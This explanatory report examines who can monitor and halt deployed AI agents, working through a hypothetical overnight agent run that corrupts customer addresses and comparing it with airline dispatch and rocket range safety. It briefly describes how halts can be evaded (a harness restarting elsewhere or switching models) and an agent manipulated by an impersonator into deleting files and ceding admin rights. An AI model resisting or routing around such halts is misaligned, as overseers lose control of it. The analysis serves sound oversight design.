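# Third-party authority to monitor and halt deployed AI agents

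## Who can watch and stop an AI agent while it runs

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as editing files, sending emails or changing entries in a database. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts. An agent run is one continuous stretch of work, from the instruction that starts the agent until it finishes or is interrupted. Runs can last for hours and reach computers that belong to several companies, with nobody approving each step. When a run goes wrong, somebody has to notice and halt it, which may mean pausing the run, removing the agent's permissions, ending its processes or withdrawing the model. An overseer is any party, other than the agent and the person who started it, that monitors the run and may be able to stop it. It might be the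 firm that deployed the agent, the company that serves the model, an independent evaluator or a public authority.

### An overnight run and the parties to it

In a hypothetical case, a heating supplier wants to merge duplicate customer records, fill in missing postcodes and replace old addresses. At ten in the evening an employee, the user, types the instruction into the harness and goes home. The supplier is the deploying firm because it put the agent to work and gave it access. It runs the harness on a server rented from a cloud host, and a model provider runs the model on its own machines. Another company, the record-holding service, stores the records. It has issued the supplier a credential, a digital key that lets the agent read and change records, and it can revoke that credential.

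The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the instruction and a few records, and the model returns a line of text requesting a new value for one address. The harness forwards the request, with the credential, to the service that holds the records. The service makes the change and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) bases much of *The Law of Stop* on this division of labour. He writes that a model "emits a request and nothing more"; only the program that holds the account turns the request into an act. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures can stop it, whatever the model produces.

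For three hours the agent makes forty edits a minute, all of them correct. At one o'clock it reaches a batch of landlords who pay for their tenants' heating. It mistakes each landlord's billing address for an outdated copy of the delivery address and overwrites it. From then on, every edit is wrong. At six in the morning the supplier's billing system will send invoices to the addresses on file.

| Party | What it can see | What it can cut off |
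|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction and the progress display; at one in the morning, nothing | The run, through the harness's own controls |
| Deploying firm | The full transcript, every tool call, and the records before and after | The run, the harness, the agent's permissions and network access |
| Model provider | The text that goes into and comes out of the model, as far as its contract allows it to look | The model's answers to this customer, or to all customers |
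| Cloud host | A busy server and its network traffic | The server and its connections |
| Record-holding service | Every change, and the credential behind it | The credential, and all further changes to the records |

Almost nothing in the middle column looks wrong. The cloud host sees a customer with a busy server. The record-holding service sees a valid credential making address changes, which is what the supplier ordered. The model provider could in principle read the exchange, but it cannot know which of the two addresses belongs to the landlord. Only the deploying firm has both the transcript and the information needed to tell that it is wrong, and its staff are asleep. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from five countries describe the same difficulty more generally: tools may act outside the boundary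 that the operator monitors, and actions taken under a trusted agent's identity can leave audit logs that look legitimate.

Step-by-step human approval would have caught the first landlord, but it is no longer practical for work on this scale. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the figure is best treated as a minimum. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would, which makes review harder. At forty edits a minute, the supplier's agent makes 19,200 edits between ten and six,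 and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 53 hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore reserve prior approval for actions where an error would be serious or hard to reverse, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records, which probably excludes a changed address.

In August 2026, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on monitoring AI agents with the power to intervene. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice distinguishes between people who approve actions beforehand ("in the loop"), people who watch and can step in ("on the loop"), and runs without human review. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to start with experiments in office hours and move to nights and weekends only once their controls have proved effective. It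 also wants firms to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute. An outsider may well see the damage first and not know whom to contact, as when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing that the agents behind it were OpenAI's.

### Forms of halt, from one run to a whole model

The narrowest halt is a pause, in which the harness stops calling the model for the next step and keeps its place in the task. The supplier can also let the run continue but remove its write permission, or the service that holds the records can revoke the agent's credential. Either the supplier or the cloud host can shut down the server. The model provider can stop answering the supplier's requests or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from all its customers. Perez adds two lower-level points of control, the processors that run the model and their electricity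 supply.

He considers each of these halts partial. If the supplier blocks one tool, the harness may retry or find another way to do the same thing. If the cloud host shuts down the server, somebody can restart the harness elsewhere. If the provider cuts off the model, the harness keeps running, with its earlier requests still in progress. It may also switch to another company's model, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in USA Today. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, because a harness is a small piece of code that can run anywhere.

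For the heating supplier that conclusion is too strong. An edit needs the credential whichever model the harness calls, so the edits end once the service holding the records revokes it. Nguyen's worry applies where nobody knows which accounts an agent can use or how many copies of its harness exist. This is the practical reason for the NCSC's advice to give each agent its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. The NCSC also wants firms to be able to "pull the plug" at once, which in Turner's account may require cutting network access and the link to the model as well as ending the agent's process. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also recommends separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where possible. An operator who has done that can shut down one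 without the others.

The wider a halt is, the more uninvolved people and firms it disrupts. Pausing the agent loses the supplier part of a night's work. Revoking the agent's credential may also lock out the supplier's call centre, if the two share it. Withdrawing the model interrupts every other firm that uses it. Whoever orders a halt that the facts did not warrant (a wrongful halt) may be liable for the losses. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in USA Today that a company that shuts off a data centre stops everything in it and risks liability and angry customers. Unless the company is also liable for failing to act, he argues, it may never be rational for it to use the switch.

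### What a halt leaves behind

Suppose somebody revokes the credential at 1:16. The wrong addresses stay in the records, and edits that the service had already accepted and queued may still go through. The billing system, which has no connection to the agent, will still print invoices at 6:00. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a similar problem with payments. Once an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel it, and somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The piece warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

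A halt therefore has to end the agent's activity and also leave the system in what is usually called a safe state, where it does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work. The European Union's AI Act requires that certain high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, never defines the term. For the supplier's run, it would have to mean something like this: no edit is in progress, the queue is empty or frozen, a list exists of every record the agent changed with its old value, and somebody has put the six o'clock invoices on hold.

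The quickest halt may not leave the system in that state. To merge two duplicate records, the agent copies the order history from one to the other and then deletes the spare. A halt between those steps leaves a harmless duplicate, but if the agent deletes before copying, the same halt leaves a customer with no history. Perez finds the same problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish cutting power immediately from a controlled stop that cuts power at the end. For agents, cutting the power can also corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what the agent changed. A controlled stop preserves more but takes longer, and the wrong edits continue in the meantime. Revoking write permission while leaving the harness and its logs intact is probably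 the best compromise in this case, but it only works if the supplier has arranged for it beforehand.

A restart condition specifies what someone must show, and to whom, before a halted system may run again. Here the supplier would want at least the landlords' addresses restored and the mistaken rule corrected. Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who can order a stop and who can approve a restart.

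### Means, authority and Perez's four questions

At ten past one, a technician on the cloud host's night shift could shut down the supplier's server with a single command, but nothing in the contract entitles him to do so on the grounds that a customer's edits look odd. He has the technical means to halt the agent but not the authority, which is the recognised right to order a halt or carry it out. The supplier's head of customer accounts has that authority and could order the run to stop without asking anyone, but she has no login to the harness. Perez regards this mismatch as the central problem with agents, and he adds that the party that profits from continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. In his view, different parties can hold the means and the authority as long as something connects them, as when a regulator orders a company to use a control that the law obliges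 the company to maintain.

He breaks the design of any stop into four questions.

- **What can be stopped?** He calls this technical affordances: at which point somebody can interrupt the system, how quickly, and with what harm to others.
- **Who may stop it?** Interruption authority covers the conditions under which a party may act and whose objections it may override.
- **On what evidence?** An epistemic trigger is the signal or threshold that justifies stepping in.
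- **Whose knowledge counts?** Epistemic standing settles who may start, confirm or contest a stop.

The supplier seems to have clear authority to halt the agent, since the run and the customers are its own. But a stop command also needs authentication, and allowing more people to order a halt gives an impostor more people to impersonate. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

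Evidence is harder to obtain, because no single edit in the landlord batch looks alarming. Perez expects this to be common, since agents often drift into violations through a series of steps that each look sensible. He reports a study in which a monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. If each edit counts as a step, though, the supplier's agent takes 3.7 steps in less than six seconds, so only an automatic halt could act on such a warning in time.

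The first person to understand an AI agent's error may be someone it affects, such as a landlord who receives an automatic notice late at night that wrongly lists his tenant's flat as his home. He cannot stop the agent and can only write to a mailbox that nobody opens until nine in the morning. On an escalator, Perez's simplest example, anyone present may press the red stop button.

### The cost of delay

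How much damage a run does before it stops depends on how fast the harm accumulates and on three delays:

*harm before the halt = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out)*

Suppose an alert takes five minutes to reach the supplier's on-call engineer. She spends ten minutes finding someone with the authority to stop another department's job, and one minute getting the credential revoked. At forty wrong edits a minute, the agent leaves 40 × (5 + 10 + 1) = 640 wrong addresses, of which 200 come from the wait for the alert, 400 from the decision and 40 from the revocation. Even with an instant alert, there would be 440. If the supplier had authorized the engineer in advance to stop any run on her own judgement, and she had decided in a minute, the total would have been 280.

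A rule can also limit the time to decide. According to Gulf News, OpenAI pauses the activity behind its most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under such a rule, a run stops even if nobody reaches a decision, which is better than waiting until someone with the right authority is available. Thirty minutes is still a long time at this pace. If the other two delays stayed the same, a supplier that used the full 30 minutes would end up with 1,440 wrong addresses.

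The formula assumes a steady rate of harm. A single large payment or the deletion of a database does all its damage at once, so prior approval remains the better safeguard for such actions. The formula also counts only the harm done before the halt, so it leaves out the misdirected invoices. With only one minute to decide, an engineer will sometimes stop a run that was doing nothing wrong. For address corrections, that mistake does little harm, and the supplier would be better off with many such mistakes than with one night like this.

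## Airline dispatch: two people, either of whom can stop a flight

US airlines specify who besides the person at the controls may stop the work, a point the heating supplier had left open. For every scheduled flight, this second person is the aircraft dispatcher, a licensed airline employee who plans flights and follows them from an office on the ground. A flight may leave only if the captain and the dispatcher both think it is safe, so either can keep it at the gate. After take-off the dispatcher has less power, and in an emergency the captain makes the final decision.

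The authority they share is legally called operational control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, defines it in *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016) as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". Part 121 is the part of the FAA's regulations that covers the airlines. *Who is the Dispatcher?* (Kim, 2018), a presentation from Southwest Airlines, traces the dispatcher's job from the air mail service and the accidents of the 1920s to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938.

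### How the rules divide responsibility

Part 121 distinguishes between domestic operations (scheduled flights within the country), flag operations (scheduled international flights) and supplemental operations (broadly, charters and cargo flights). The airline is responsible for operational control in all three. For domestic and flag flights, sections 121.533 and 121.535 divide the work between the captain and the dispatcher in almost identical words. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2008) makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight's progress, pass on any information needed for its safety, and cancel or redispatch it if it cannot operate safely as planned. Redispatching a flight means releasing it again on new terms, for example to another airport. During the flight, the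 captain commands the aircraft and crew and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

The dispatcher must cancel or redispatch a flight as soon as either she or the captain thinks it is unsafe. In Perez's terms, the trigger is one qualified person's opinion. The dispatcher does not have to convince the captain, and she has to act on the captain's doubts even if she thinks he is too cautious.

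The two sections list the dispatcher's duties in the same words except for one phrase. A domestic dispatcher issues "necessary information", while a dispatcher of international flights issues "necessary instructions and information". The added word appears to let the second dispatcher instruct the captain, but it probably makes little difference in flight, because both sections give the captain full control of the aircraft's operation and the same emergency rule covers both kinds of flight.

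### A winter flight from Denver to Boston

Suppose a domestic flight is due to leave Denver for Boston on an evening when forecasters expect snow in New England. Before releasing it, the dispatcher must know the reported and forecast weather along the whole route. Federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, also set limits she cannot waive. She may not release an instrument flight unless the forecast for Boston meets the airline's authorized minimums at the expected time of arrival. She must name an alternate airport unless the forecast shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after it. Tonight's forecast is worse, so she names Hartford. Because the forecasts for Boston and Hartford are both marginal, she must add a second alternate, and she chooses Philadelphia.

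Even when a flight meets all of these limits, the captain and the dispatcher may sign the release only if both believe that the flight can be made safely (section 121.663, *Responsibility for dispatch release*, eCFR). The dispatcher can let someone else sign for her but cannot delegate her authority to dispatch. Under section 121.593, no one may start the flight without her specific authorization.

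A dispatcher who is uneasy about a flight can keep it on the ground by withholding her signature, without ordering a halt or proving that anything is wrong. Her authorization also expires if a domestic flight spends more than one hour on the ground at a planned stop, or an international flight more than six. The flight then needs a new authorization before it can leave.

Two hours into the flight, the dispatcher sees that the snow in Boston is heavier than forecast, and she has to tell the captain. Under section 121.627, he may not continue towards an airport if either of them thinks the flight cannot be completed safely. Normally they would agree to divert to Hartford or Philadelphia and amend the release, which requires both to consent.

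The section has one exception, which depends on the captain's opinion alone. He may continue to Boston if he believes that no safer procedure exists, and the flight then counts as an emergency. The dispatcher can therefore rule out the destination, and the captain can overrule her only on that ground. A separate rule on icing, section 121.629, also forbids continuing if either of them expects ice that might endanger the flight, and it has no such exception. In an emergency, however, the captain may depart from any rule in the chapter as far as safety requires.

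Suppose the captain decides that Boston is still the safest choice, but the dispatcher prefers Philadelphia and wants to declare an emergency to send him there. Section 121.557 requires a dispatcher who learns of an emergency to inform the captain, find out what he has decided and record it. The FAA (2010) concluded in a legal interpretation that she may not declare an emergency against the captain's determination. She may declare one herself, and take any action she considers necessary, only if she cannot reach him or loses contact with him.

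When a dispatcher loses contact with a flight, her authority is at its widest, though she has the least means of using it. She can alert air traffic control and ask Boston to clear a runway, but she has no link to the aircraft's controls. Unlike most AI agents, an aircraft in flight also cannot pause. It reaches a safe state only on the ground, and the captain has to land it. This is probably the best argument for leaving the final decision to him, since an order from the dispatcher that he could not carry out safely would add a second danger.

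A captain or dispatcher who uses emergency authority must keep air traffic control and the airline's dispatch centres informed, according to the text of section 121.557 on the aviation website RisingUp. The person who declared the emergency must also send the head of the FAA a written report of any deviation from the rules. A dispatcher must do so within ten days of the emergency, and a captain within ten days of returning to his home base.

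### What the dispatcher's role rests on

Someone who is untrained, exhausted, badly informed or out of contact can make little use of a right to refuse, and several other rules deal with those conditions.

- A dispatcher must hold a federal certificate. Section 121.463, in the eCFR's *Aircraft dispatcher qualifications*, also requires training for the group of aircraft concerned and at least five hours spent observing flight operations.
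- The airline has to start each shift early enough for the dispatcher to study the weather before releasing anything. According to LegalFix's *Aircraft dispatcher duty time limitations*, which reproduces section 121.465, she stays on duty until her flights have landed or left her jurisdiction, or until another qualified dispatcher relieves her. A shift normally lasts no more than ten consecutive hours, and the text on RisingUp gives dispatchers 24 consecutive hours off in every seven days, or the equivalent within a month.
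- Section 121.99 requires a two-way link between the aircraft and the dispatch office over the entire route. Under the eCFR's *Communications facilities*, the link must be reliable and rapid and, except in an emergency, independent of any system that the US government operates. The dispatcher therefore does not have to go through air traffic control to reach her captain.
- Information on the aircraft comes from the airline's maintenance control staff, who track the condition of each aircraft in real time and inform the dispatcher.

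In another legal interpretation, the FAA cites a 1977 memo that took "rapid" communication to mean less than four minutes. An airliner at 450 knots covers 30 nautical miles in that time. That delay is tolerable when a storm is an hour ahead, but too long to help with a failure that develops in seconds. The FAA has also had to police the dispatch link's independence from air traffic control. Its *Compliance with Flight Dispatch Communications for Flag Air Carriers* responded to an audit that raised concerns about airlines using foreign air traffic control systems for dispatch.

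The number of flights per dispatcher is much less definite. The FAA guidance mentions only that a dispatcher may monitor "several aircraft" at once while planning and releasing others. It warns that an emergency on one flight greatly increases the dispatcher's workload and can lead to errors that endanger the other flights, and it advises airlines to have procedures for handing those flights to a colleague. That requires a colleague with time to take them, and there may be few when a storm closes a large airport and many dispatchers need help at once.

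Software makes the workload manageable but creates other problems. *Automation and the Dispatcher* (Jansen, 2016), a presentation by an FAA official, lists over-reliance on automation, programs that do not connect to each other, and pilots and dispatchers working from different information. The last is especially awkward when two people must each judge the flight. If the captain's weather information is half an hour older than the dispatcher's, they may disagree about a flight they would agree on if they had the same data.

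### Charter flights and other countries

In supplemental operations, section 121.537 makes the captain jointly responsible with the airline's director of operations instead of a dispatcher. The director may delegate the work but not the responsibility. The director often delegates the work to a flight follower, who plans the flight, prepares the release and tracks the flight's progress. The captain cannot authorize his own release, so a second person still has to approve the departure.

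On paper, the captain and the director share more responsibility than the captain and dispatcher of a scheduled flight. They are jointly responsible for starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight, whereas the captain and dispatcher share responsibility only for planning, delay and release. But the surrounding rules are weaker, with fewer guarantees that the overseer will be rested, informed and able to reach the crew. Section 121.627 bans continuing a flight in unsafe conditions, but on a charter the captain alone judges whether conditions are unsafe. He must also find the weather information himself, while on a scheduled flight the dispatcher must send it to him. According to the FAA, the duty-hour limits do not apply to dispatchers who work only on supplemental flights. The eCFR's *Communications facilities* section for these operations does not require a rapid link for all-cargo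 flights in aircraft with more than two engines.

Other countries leave the decision to the captain. European Union rules, for instance, require an airline to have a system of operational control but do not require licensed dispatchers. An airline there may employ dispatchers who do much the same work as American ones, and the captain can take their advice, but the law does not require their agreement for the flight to depart.

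### An overseer on the airline's payroll

The dispatcher works for the airline, which loses money when she stops a flight. Jansen describes safety as the primary purpose of the job and serving as the focal point for the economics of daily operations as a secondary one. According to Kim, dispatchers at Southwest make both safety decisions about a flight and commercial decisions about the network. In Kim's example, a single flight from Norfolk to Baltimore could affect more than 820 others through passengers' connections. A dispatcher who holds that flight for safety reasons may spend the rest of her shift dealing with the consequences.

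The dispatcher and the captain work for the same airline, so they are less independent of each other than the two signatures make them seem. Both have some protection, because the law makes each of them personally responsible and neither needs a manager's permission to refuse a flight. Pressure from the airline is more likely to come as a remark about delays than as an order to fly.

Alaska Airlines flight 261 is the best-documented case of such a remark. On 31 January 2000, an MD-83 left Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, for Seattle, with a planned stop in San Francisco. During the climb, the horizontal stabilizer jammed. This adjustable surface on the tail keeps the aircraft in balance, so the pilots at first had to pull on the controls with up to 50 pounds of force to keep the nose up. Turning back at once would have meant landing above the maximum weight or flying for about 45 minutes to burn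 fuel, and the airline's checklists had no instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. The pilots flew on and later discussed the problem by radio with the airline's dispatch and maintenance staff.

The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003), reproduces part of the conversation. By 3:50 p.m., the captain wanted to land in Los Angeles instead of San Francisco, and a maintenance employee asked him why. At 3:52, a dispatcher in Seattle gave him the weather in San Francisco. The dispatcher accepted that the flight would go to Los Angeles if safety required it, but added that congestion there would delay its next departure by an hour to an hour and a half. The captain replied that he had not wanted to hear about congestion and was "concerned about overflying suitable airports". He asked whether an instructor could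 help with the fault and got no answer. A few minutes later, the dispatcher told him the runway in San Francisco was probably dry.

The captain then compared the winds. San Francisco had a direct crosswind, while the wind in Los Angeles would reduce his speed over the ground on landing. The dispatcher agreed that this favored Los Angeles, and the captain confirmed the choice at 3:58. About eleven minutes later, while discussing the fault with a mechanic, he ran the stabilizer's motor again. The jammed stabilizer broke free and the aircraft dived about 7,000 feet. The pilots regained control for a time, but the aircraft dived again and hit the Pacific at about 4:21, killing all 88 people on board.

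The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, attributed the crash to worn threads in the mechanism that moves the stabilizer and to Alaska Airlines' insufficient lubrication of that mechanism, not to the dispatcher. The airline had lengthened the intervals between lubrications and inspections with the FAA's approval. The board considered the captain's choice of Los Angeles prudent and concluded that dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence the crew to continue to San Francisco. On the recording, when a flight attendant suggested to the captain that the company was pressuring him, he answered both no and yes.

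The arrangement worked in one respect, because the captain had the final authority and used it to get his diversion within about six minutes of the remark about delays. But under the rules, the dispatcher is meant to be a second person who might stop a flight, and here the dispatcher was giving reasons to continue. The cockpit recorder kept only about the last half hour, so the first discussions between the crew and the ground are lost, but nobody in the recorded conversation told the crew to land as soon as possible. To do that, someone would have needed to know about the worn threads, which nobody did, or to have a rule that a jammed stabilizer was sufficient reason to land. The NTSB later asked for such a rule, under which pilots would complete the checklist, try nothing beyond it and, if it failed, land at the nearest suitable airport. A dispatcher could enforce that rule without understanding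 the fault.

The board also recommended that FAA inspectors oversee airlines' dispatch and maintenance control staff, check that they support pilots who have a dangerous malfunction, and instruct them not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. In its guidance, first issued in 2010, the FAA cites the accident and asks airlines to keep business management clearly separate from operational control. It adds that business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or the dispatcher.

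The separation is incomplete. Under the same guidance, marketing, customer service and finance departments may oversee the business side of an airline's control centre, and dispatchers may also handle customer service or crew scheduling. The guidance is advisory, and airlines may comply with the underlying regulations in other ways. A ban on mentioning the schedule is also difficult to apply, because a captain choosing between two equally safe airports has good reason to ask about delays. The NTSB's wording handles this fairly well, because it forbids dispatchers from suggesting that a flight continue to keep to the schedule but lets them answer a captain's question.

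### Whether joint responsibility makes flying safer

The FAA argued in its 2016 guidance that joint responsibility reduces errors of judgement because it forces the captain and the dispatcher to coordinate closely. The guidance includes no accident rates with and without a dispatcher to support this, and they would be hard to produce. All scheduled US airlines must use dispatchers, so the country has no comparable group of airlines without them. Charter and cargo operators fly other routes at other hours, often with older aircraft, so a difference in their accident rates could have many causes. Comparisons with Europe have the same problem, and are further complicated because many European airlines employ dispatchers voluntarily.

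The successes are also hard to count. If the dispatcher in Denver refuses to sign, the flight stays on the ground overnight, and nobody finds out whether it would have crashed. The written reports under section 121.557 cover emergencies, so they would not include her refusal. A useful study would need the airlines' own records of refused releases and disagreements en route, along with data on the weather that followed.

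Without such figures, the argument is strongest for weather and other hazards that build up over an hour or more. The dispatcher can follow them across a whole region while the crew is busy flying, and four minutes is quick enough to pass on a warning. The argument is weaker for a mechanical fault that neither the dispatcher nor the crew understands. Requiring two signatures before departure adds little work when both people approve the flight, which is perhaps reason enough to keep the requirement even if its effect on safety is modest.

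## Rocket launches: a safety officer who can destroy the vehicle

A range safety officer can end a rocket's flight by radio for as long as the rocket could endanger people below, usually by blowing it up, and does not need the launch company's consent. A range is the area over which rockets fly after launch, together with the radars, antennas and control rooms that track them. The US Space Force runs two, the Eastern Range at Cape Canaveral in Florida and the Western Range at Vandenberg in California. Since 2017, an onboard computer has made the officer's decision on many launches, using rules that people set before the flight.

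### One officer with the final say

The safety officer's title is mission flight control officer. The range safety instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force that operates both ranges, describes this officer as the "sole decision-making authority" on terminating a flight. The officer answers to the range commander. The launch company may request special mission rules beforehand, which the range's safety office must approve, but it has no share of the responsibility during the flight, unlike a captain, who shares responsibility with a dispatcher.

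The safety officer follows the rocket on a map that shows its instantaneous impact point, the place where it would hit the ground if its engines stopped at that moment, ignoring air resistance. The safety office has drawn destruct lines on the map, far enough from towns and other protected areas that debris from a rocket destroyed at the line would not reach them. If valid tracking data show that the impact point will cross a destruct line, the officer may terminate the flight. He may also terminate it if the impact point has crossed no line but the rocket is flying so erratically that he judges it too dangerous to continue. In the first moments of flight, he is helped by observers near the launch pad and by cameras that show a vertical reference line.

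The safety officer has little time to consult anyone. Range staff often have to act within seconds, according to *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study of safety officers' work. When a company supplies its own tracking equipment, Space Systems Command generally accepts a delay of up to a quarter of a second before the data appear on the officer's screen. Officers use simulators to practise destroying rockets.

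According to Phipps in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, the officer halts a rocket by sending a command to arm and destroy it. This disperses the propellants, so the rocket can no longer propel itself and its debris falls within a controlled area. A rocket without a crew can be made safe by destroying it, whereas an aircraft has to land. That makes it far easier to give an outsider the final decision, because the outsider can carry it out without the company's help.

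The officer has no commercial interest in the launch, but his employer, Space Systems Command, often has an interest in its success because it also buys launches for the Space Force. On those flights, the customer and the safety authority belong to the same organization.

### Losing sight of the rocket

A safety officer who loses tracking cannot tell whether the rocket is still on course. The safety office therefore calculates a data loss flight time for each point on the planned path. This is the shortest time in which a rocket in normal flight could turn and put a protected area within reach of its debris. Once that much time has passed without data, the officer has to allow for the worst turn the rocket could have made. The officer may also terminate the flight if no sensor has found the rocket by the time it could first endanger anyone. Each officer has two manual timers to use as stopwatches,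 probably for cases like these.

Missing data alone are therefore a trigger. The heating supplier could likewise have its agent pause whenever the monitoring feed fails for longer than the agent would need to do serious damage. However, a fault in the monitoring can then end a good run.

In May 2017, a ground equipment problem ended the first test flight of Electron, a rocket built by the American-New Zealand company Rocket Lab. The company had contracted flight safety officers from White Sands Missile Range, a US Army site in New Mexico, to monitor the launch from New Zealand. About four minutes into the flight, the ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket at 224 km, and the officers terminated the flight as their procedures required, according to a company statement in SpaceNews. Electron's termination system shuts down the engines (Los Angeles Times, *Ground equipment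 problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says*, 2017).

The rocket was on course. A contractor had failed to switch on error correction in the device that turned radio signals into position data for the officers, and this corrupted much of the data. Rocket Lab's own equipment received good data throughout. When investigators replayed the recorded signals through a correctly configured device, the problem disappeared. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box" but praised the officers' professionalism. The Army's *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* (Roberts, 2018) also acknowledges that the rocket was following a safe path.

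This was a wrongful halt, although the officers made the right decision on the data they had. A rule that let them wait for the company's telemetry would have saved the rocket, but it would also have let the company argue for more time whenever the officers lost contact, which a fixed limit is meant to prevent. A better remedy is a second tracking source that the officers have checked before launch. When a company supplies the tracking on Space Systems Command's ranges, the command requires that no single failure can cause the loss of all tracking data. Rocket Lab corrected the setting, made no major changes to the rocket and reached orbit on its next attempt, in January 2018.

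### How expected casualties set the limits

For commercial launches, the FAA licenses the company and sets the safety rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements* limit the total risk to the public to 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. This total covers people on the ground and at sea. Separate limits apply to people in aircraft and staff working nearby. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million.

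A launch can meet those limits and still have a failure that would be catastrophic if it happened. The rules therefore also use conditional expected casualties, the number of casualties to expect if a particular failure occurs. The two quantities are related roughly as follows:

*expected casualties = sum over all failures of (probability of the failure × conditional expected casualties)*

Suppose an engine fault has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring and would cause 0.05 casualties on average, because debris might fall on a suburb. The fault adds 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 to the total expected casualties, half of what the rules allow. But section 450.108, the rule on flight abort, requires the most reliable kind of termination system if a fault would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average when it occurs, and this one would cause five times that.

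| Casualties to expect if the failure occurs | What the company must have |
|---|---|
| No more than 0.001 | No termination system on this ground |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A termination system in which no credible fault can increase the risk to the public, tested beyond the conditions it should meet in flight |
| More than 0.01 | A termination system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence |

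These thresholds apply to areas the operator does not control and to any reasonably foreseeable failure in a significant period of flight. The FAA considers a period significant if it is long enough for a measure such as flight abort to materially reduce the danger. A company can avoid the requirement by convincing the agency that the rocket itself is reliable enough. Outside this exception, an advantage of the conditional figure is that a company cannot lower it by claiming that a failure is unlikely, which is hard to disprove for a new rocket.

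A reliability of 0.999 allows one failure in 1,000 uses. A company would need about 3,000 successes in a row to demonstrate this at 95 percent confidence by testing alone, so it also has to rely on design and analysis. The requirement applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and to any on the ground. If both only just meet it and fail independently, the whole system fails about twice in 1,000 uses.

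The company must then work out limits that define when the flight has to end. Besides keeping the risk within the permitted totals, the limits must stop a rocket that can no longer achieve a useful mission from continuing if that would increase the danger. They must also prevent it from entering a stretch that exposes many more people if a critical reading is outside its expected range. Under section 450.108, the termination system must end the flight in three situations:

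- valid real-time data show that the rocket has crossed a limit;
- the rocket is approaching a condition that could disable the termination system, and flying on could take it over a limit;
- tracking data are invalid, and flying on could take it over a limit.

The limits also have to allow for the delay between a violation and the moment the system takes effect, so rocket engineers set the line further from the people it protects. If the impact point travels three kilometres a second and termination takes two seconds, the line has to be at least six kilometres further away. Engineers can calculate this distance only if they know the delay in advance.

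The rules also require a company to design its limits to avoid an abort that would put the public at greater collective risk than continued flight. For example, if a rocket is off course over the sea and the wind would carry its debris towards a town, waiting a few seconds may be safer than destroying it immediately. This requirement protects the public, but not the owners of the rocket or its cargo.

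### Independence inside the company

Neither section 450.108 nor the reliability rule, section 450.145, requires the person operating the termination system to be independent of the launch company. The officer's unilateral authority at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg comes from the Space Force's control of the range, so a company that launches elsewhere may operate its own termination system under an FAA licence.

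The federal rules require some independence within the company. A team separate from the developers must test safety-critical software, and nobody may approve their own work on it. The company must also appoint a safety official who can examine every part of the operation and take concerns directly to the mission director, who gives final approval to proceed. The mission director must ensure that those concerns are addressed. But the rules give the official no separate veto, unlike a dispatcher, who can stop a flight by refusing to sign the release.

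One requirement addresses Perez's mismatch between means and authority. The company must specify, by name or position, who may issue hold and abort commands, and give those people direct access to the real-time information they need. It must also record the communication channels that support safety-critical systems during the countdown.

### The officer's replacement by a computer

On 19 February 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station became the first rocket to rely on an autonomous flight safety system to protect the public. The system compares data from sensors on the rocket with mission rules and can order the rocket's destruction without a signal from the ground. According to Phipps, earlier versions had flown without control of the termination equipment.

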